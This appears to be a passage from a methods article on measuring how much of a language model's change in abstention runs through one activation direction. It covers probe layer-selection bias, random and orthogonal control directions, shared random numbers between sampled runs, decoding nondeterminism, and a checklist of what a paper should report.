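Cho and colleagues measured the bias from choosing a layer for their probes by choosing the layer again within each training set and testing it on questions not used for that choice. The AUC differed by 0.005 for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 for GPT-2 Large, which suggests the bias is small for probes. But a share based on a few hundred replies is much noisier, so the largest of many shares can be much further from its true value.

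The fraction also needs a baseline, because editing any direction may change some replies. One baseline is the same swap along random directions, which measures how often swapping an arbitrary direction changes replies. In a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, this swap typically moves the activation by only about 1/48 of the distance between the two questions' activations, so it doesn't test whether a larger disturbance would change replies. Testing that requires moving the activation as far as the real edit does, either in random directions or at right angles to the candidate direction.

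One random direction isn't enough to show how much the baseline varies. If the candidate is no different from a random direction, it has a 1 in 100 chance of having a larger effect than all of 99 random directions. In Cho and colleagues' steering tests on six models, the learned direction's effect exceeded the orthogonal direction's by 4.1 to 9.6 points. The learned direction's smallest effect was 2.8 points, so in that model the orthogonal direction must have moved the error rate at least 1.3 points the other way.

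### Sharing random numbers between runs

When a model samples its replies, two runs on the same question can differ without any edit. Suppose an edit raises the probability of abstaining from 50% to 55%. With independent random numbers, the edited and unedited runs differ on half of the questions. If both runs use the same random number between 0 and 1 for each question, and each run abstains when that number is below its own probability of abstaining, they differ on only 5%. The average effect is 5 points with both methods, but independent sampling needs about ten times as many questions for the same precision.

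Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee this. Mahale points out that each random number should depend only on the run and the step, because otherwise one extra draw in either run means the two no longer use the same random numbers at the same steps. Even when the numbers match, a small change in one token's probability shifts the cutoffs for every token after it in the list. In a simulation with 32 tokens, two runs picked the same token 41% of the time when they shared the random number, and 82% of the time with the best possible method of pairing the draws.

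Replies can still vary when the model always chooses the most probable token, as in Che and Li's work. Mahale cites a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 replies generated this way from one prompt included 80 different texts, because the server's load affected the arithmetic. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, so short answers may be less affected. Running the questions twice without an edit shows how many replies change for this reason, and an edit's effect counts only if it exceeds that level.

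### What to report

A paper that gives a fraction should state:

- the abstention rate in all four runs and the number of matched pairs
- how it scored mixed answers, and whether it scored first tokens or full replies
- the sensitivity and specificity of the scoring in each run, and whether it corrected the rates
- intervals for the total effect and each share, and what it resampled
- which data it used to choose the direction, layer and token, and how many it tried
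- the effects of the control directions
- how the model chose its tokens, and how often an unedited rerun changed the reply
- which pairs or models it left out, and why
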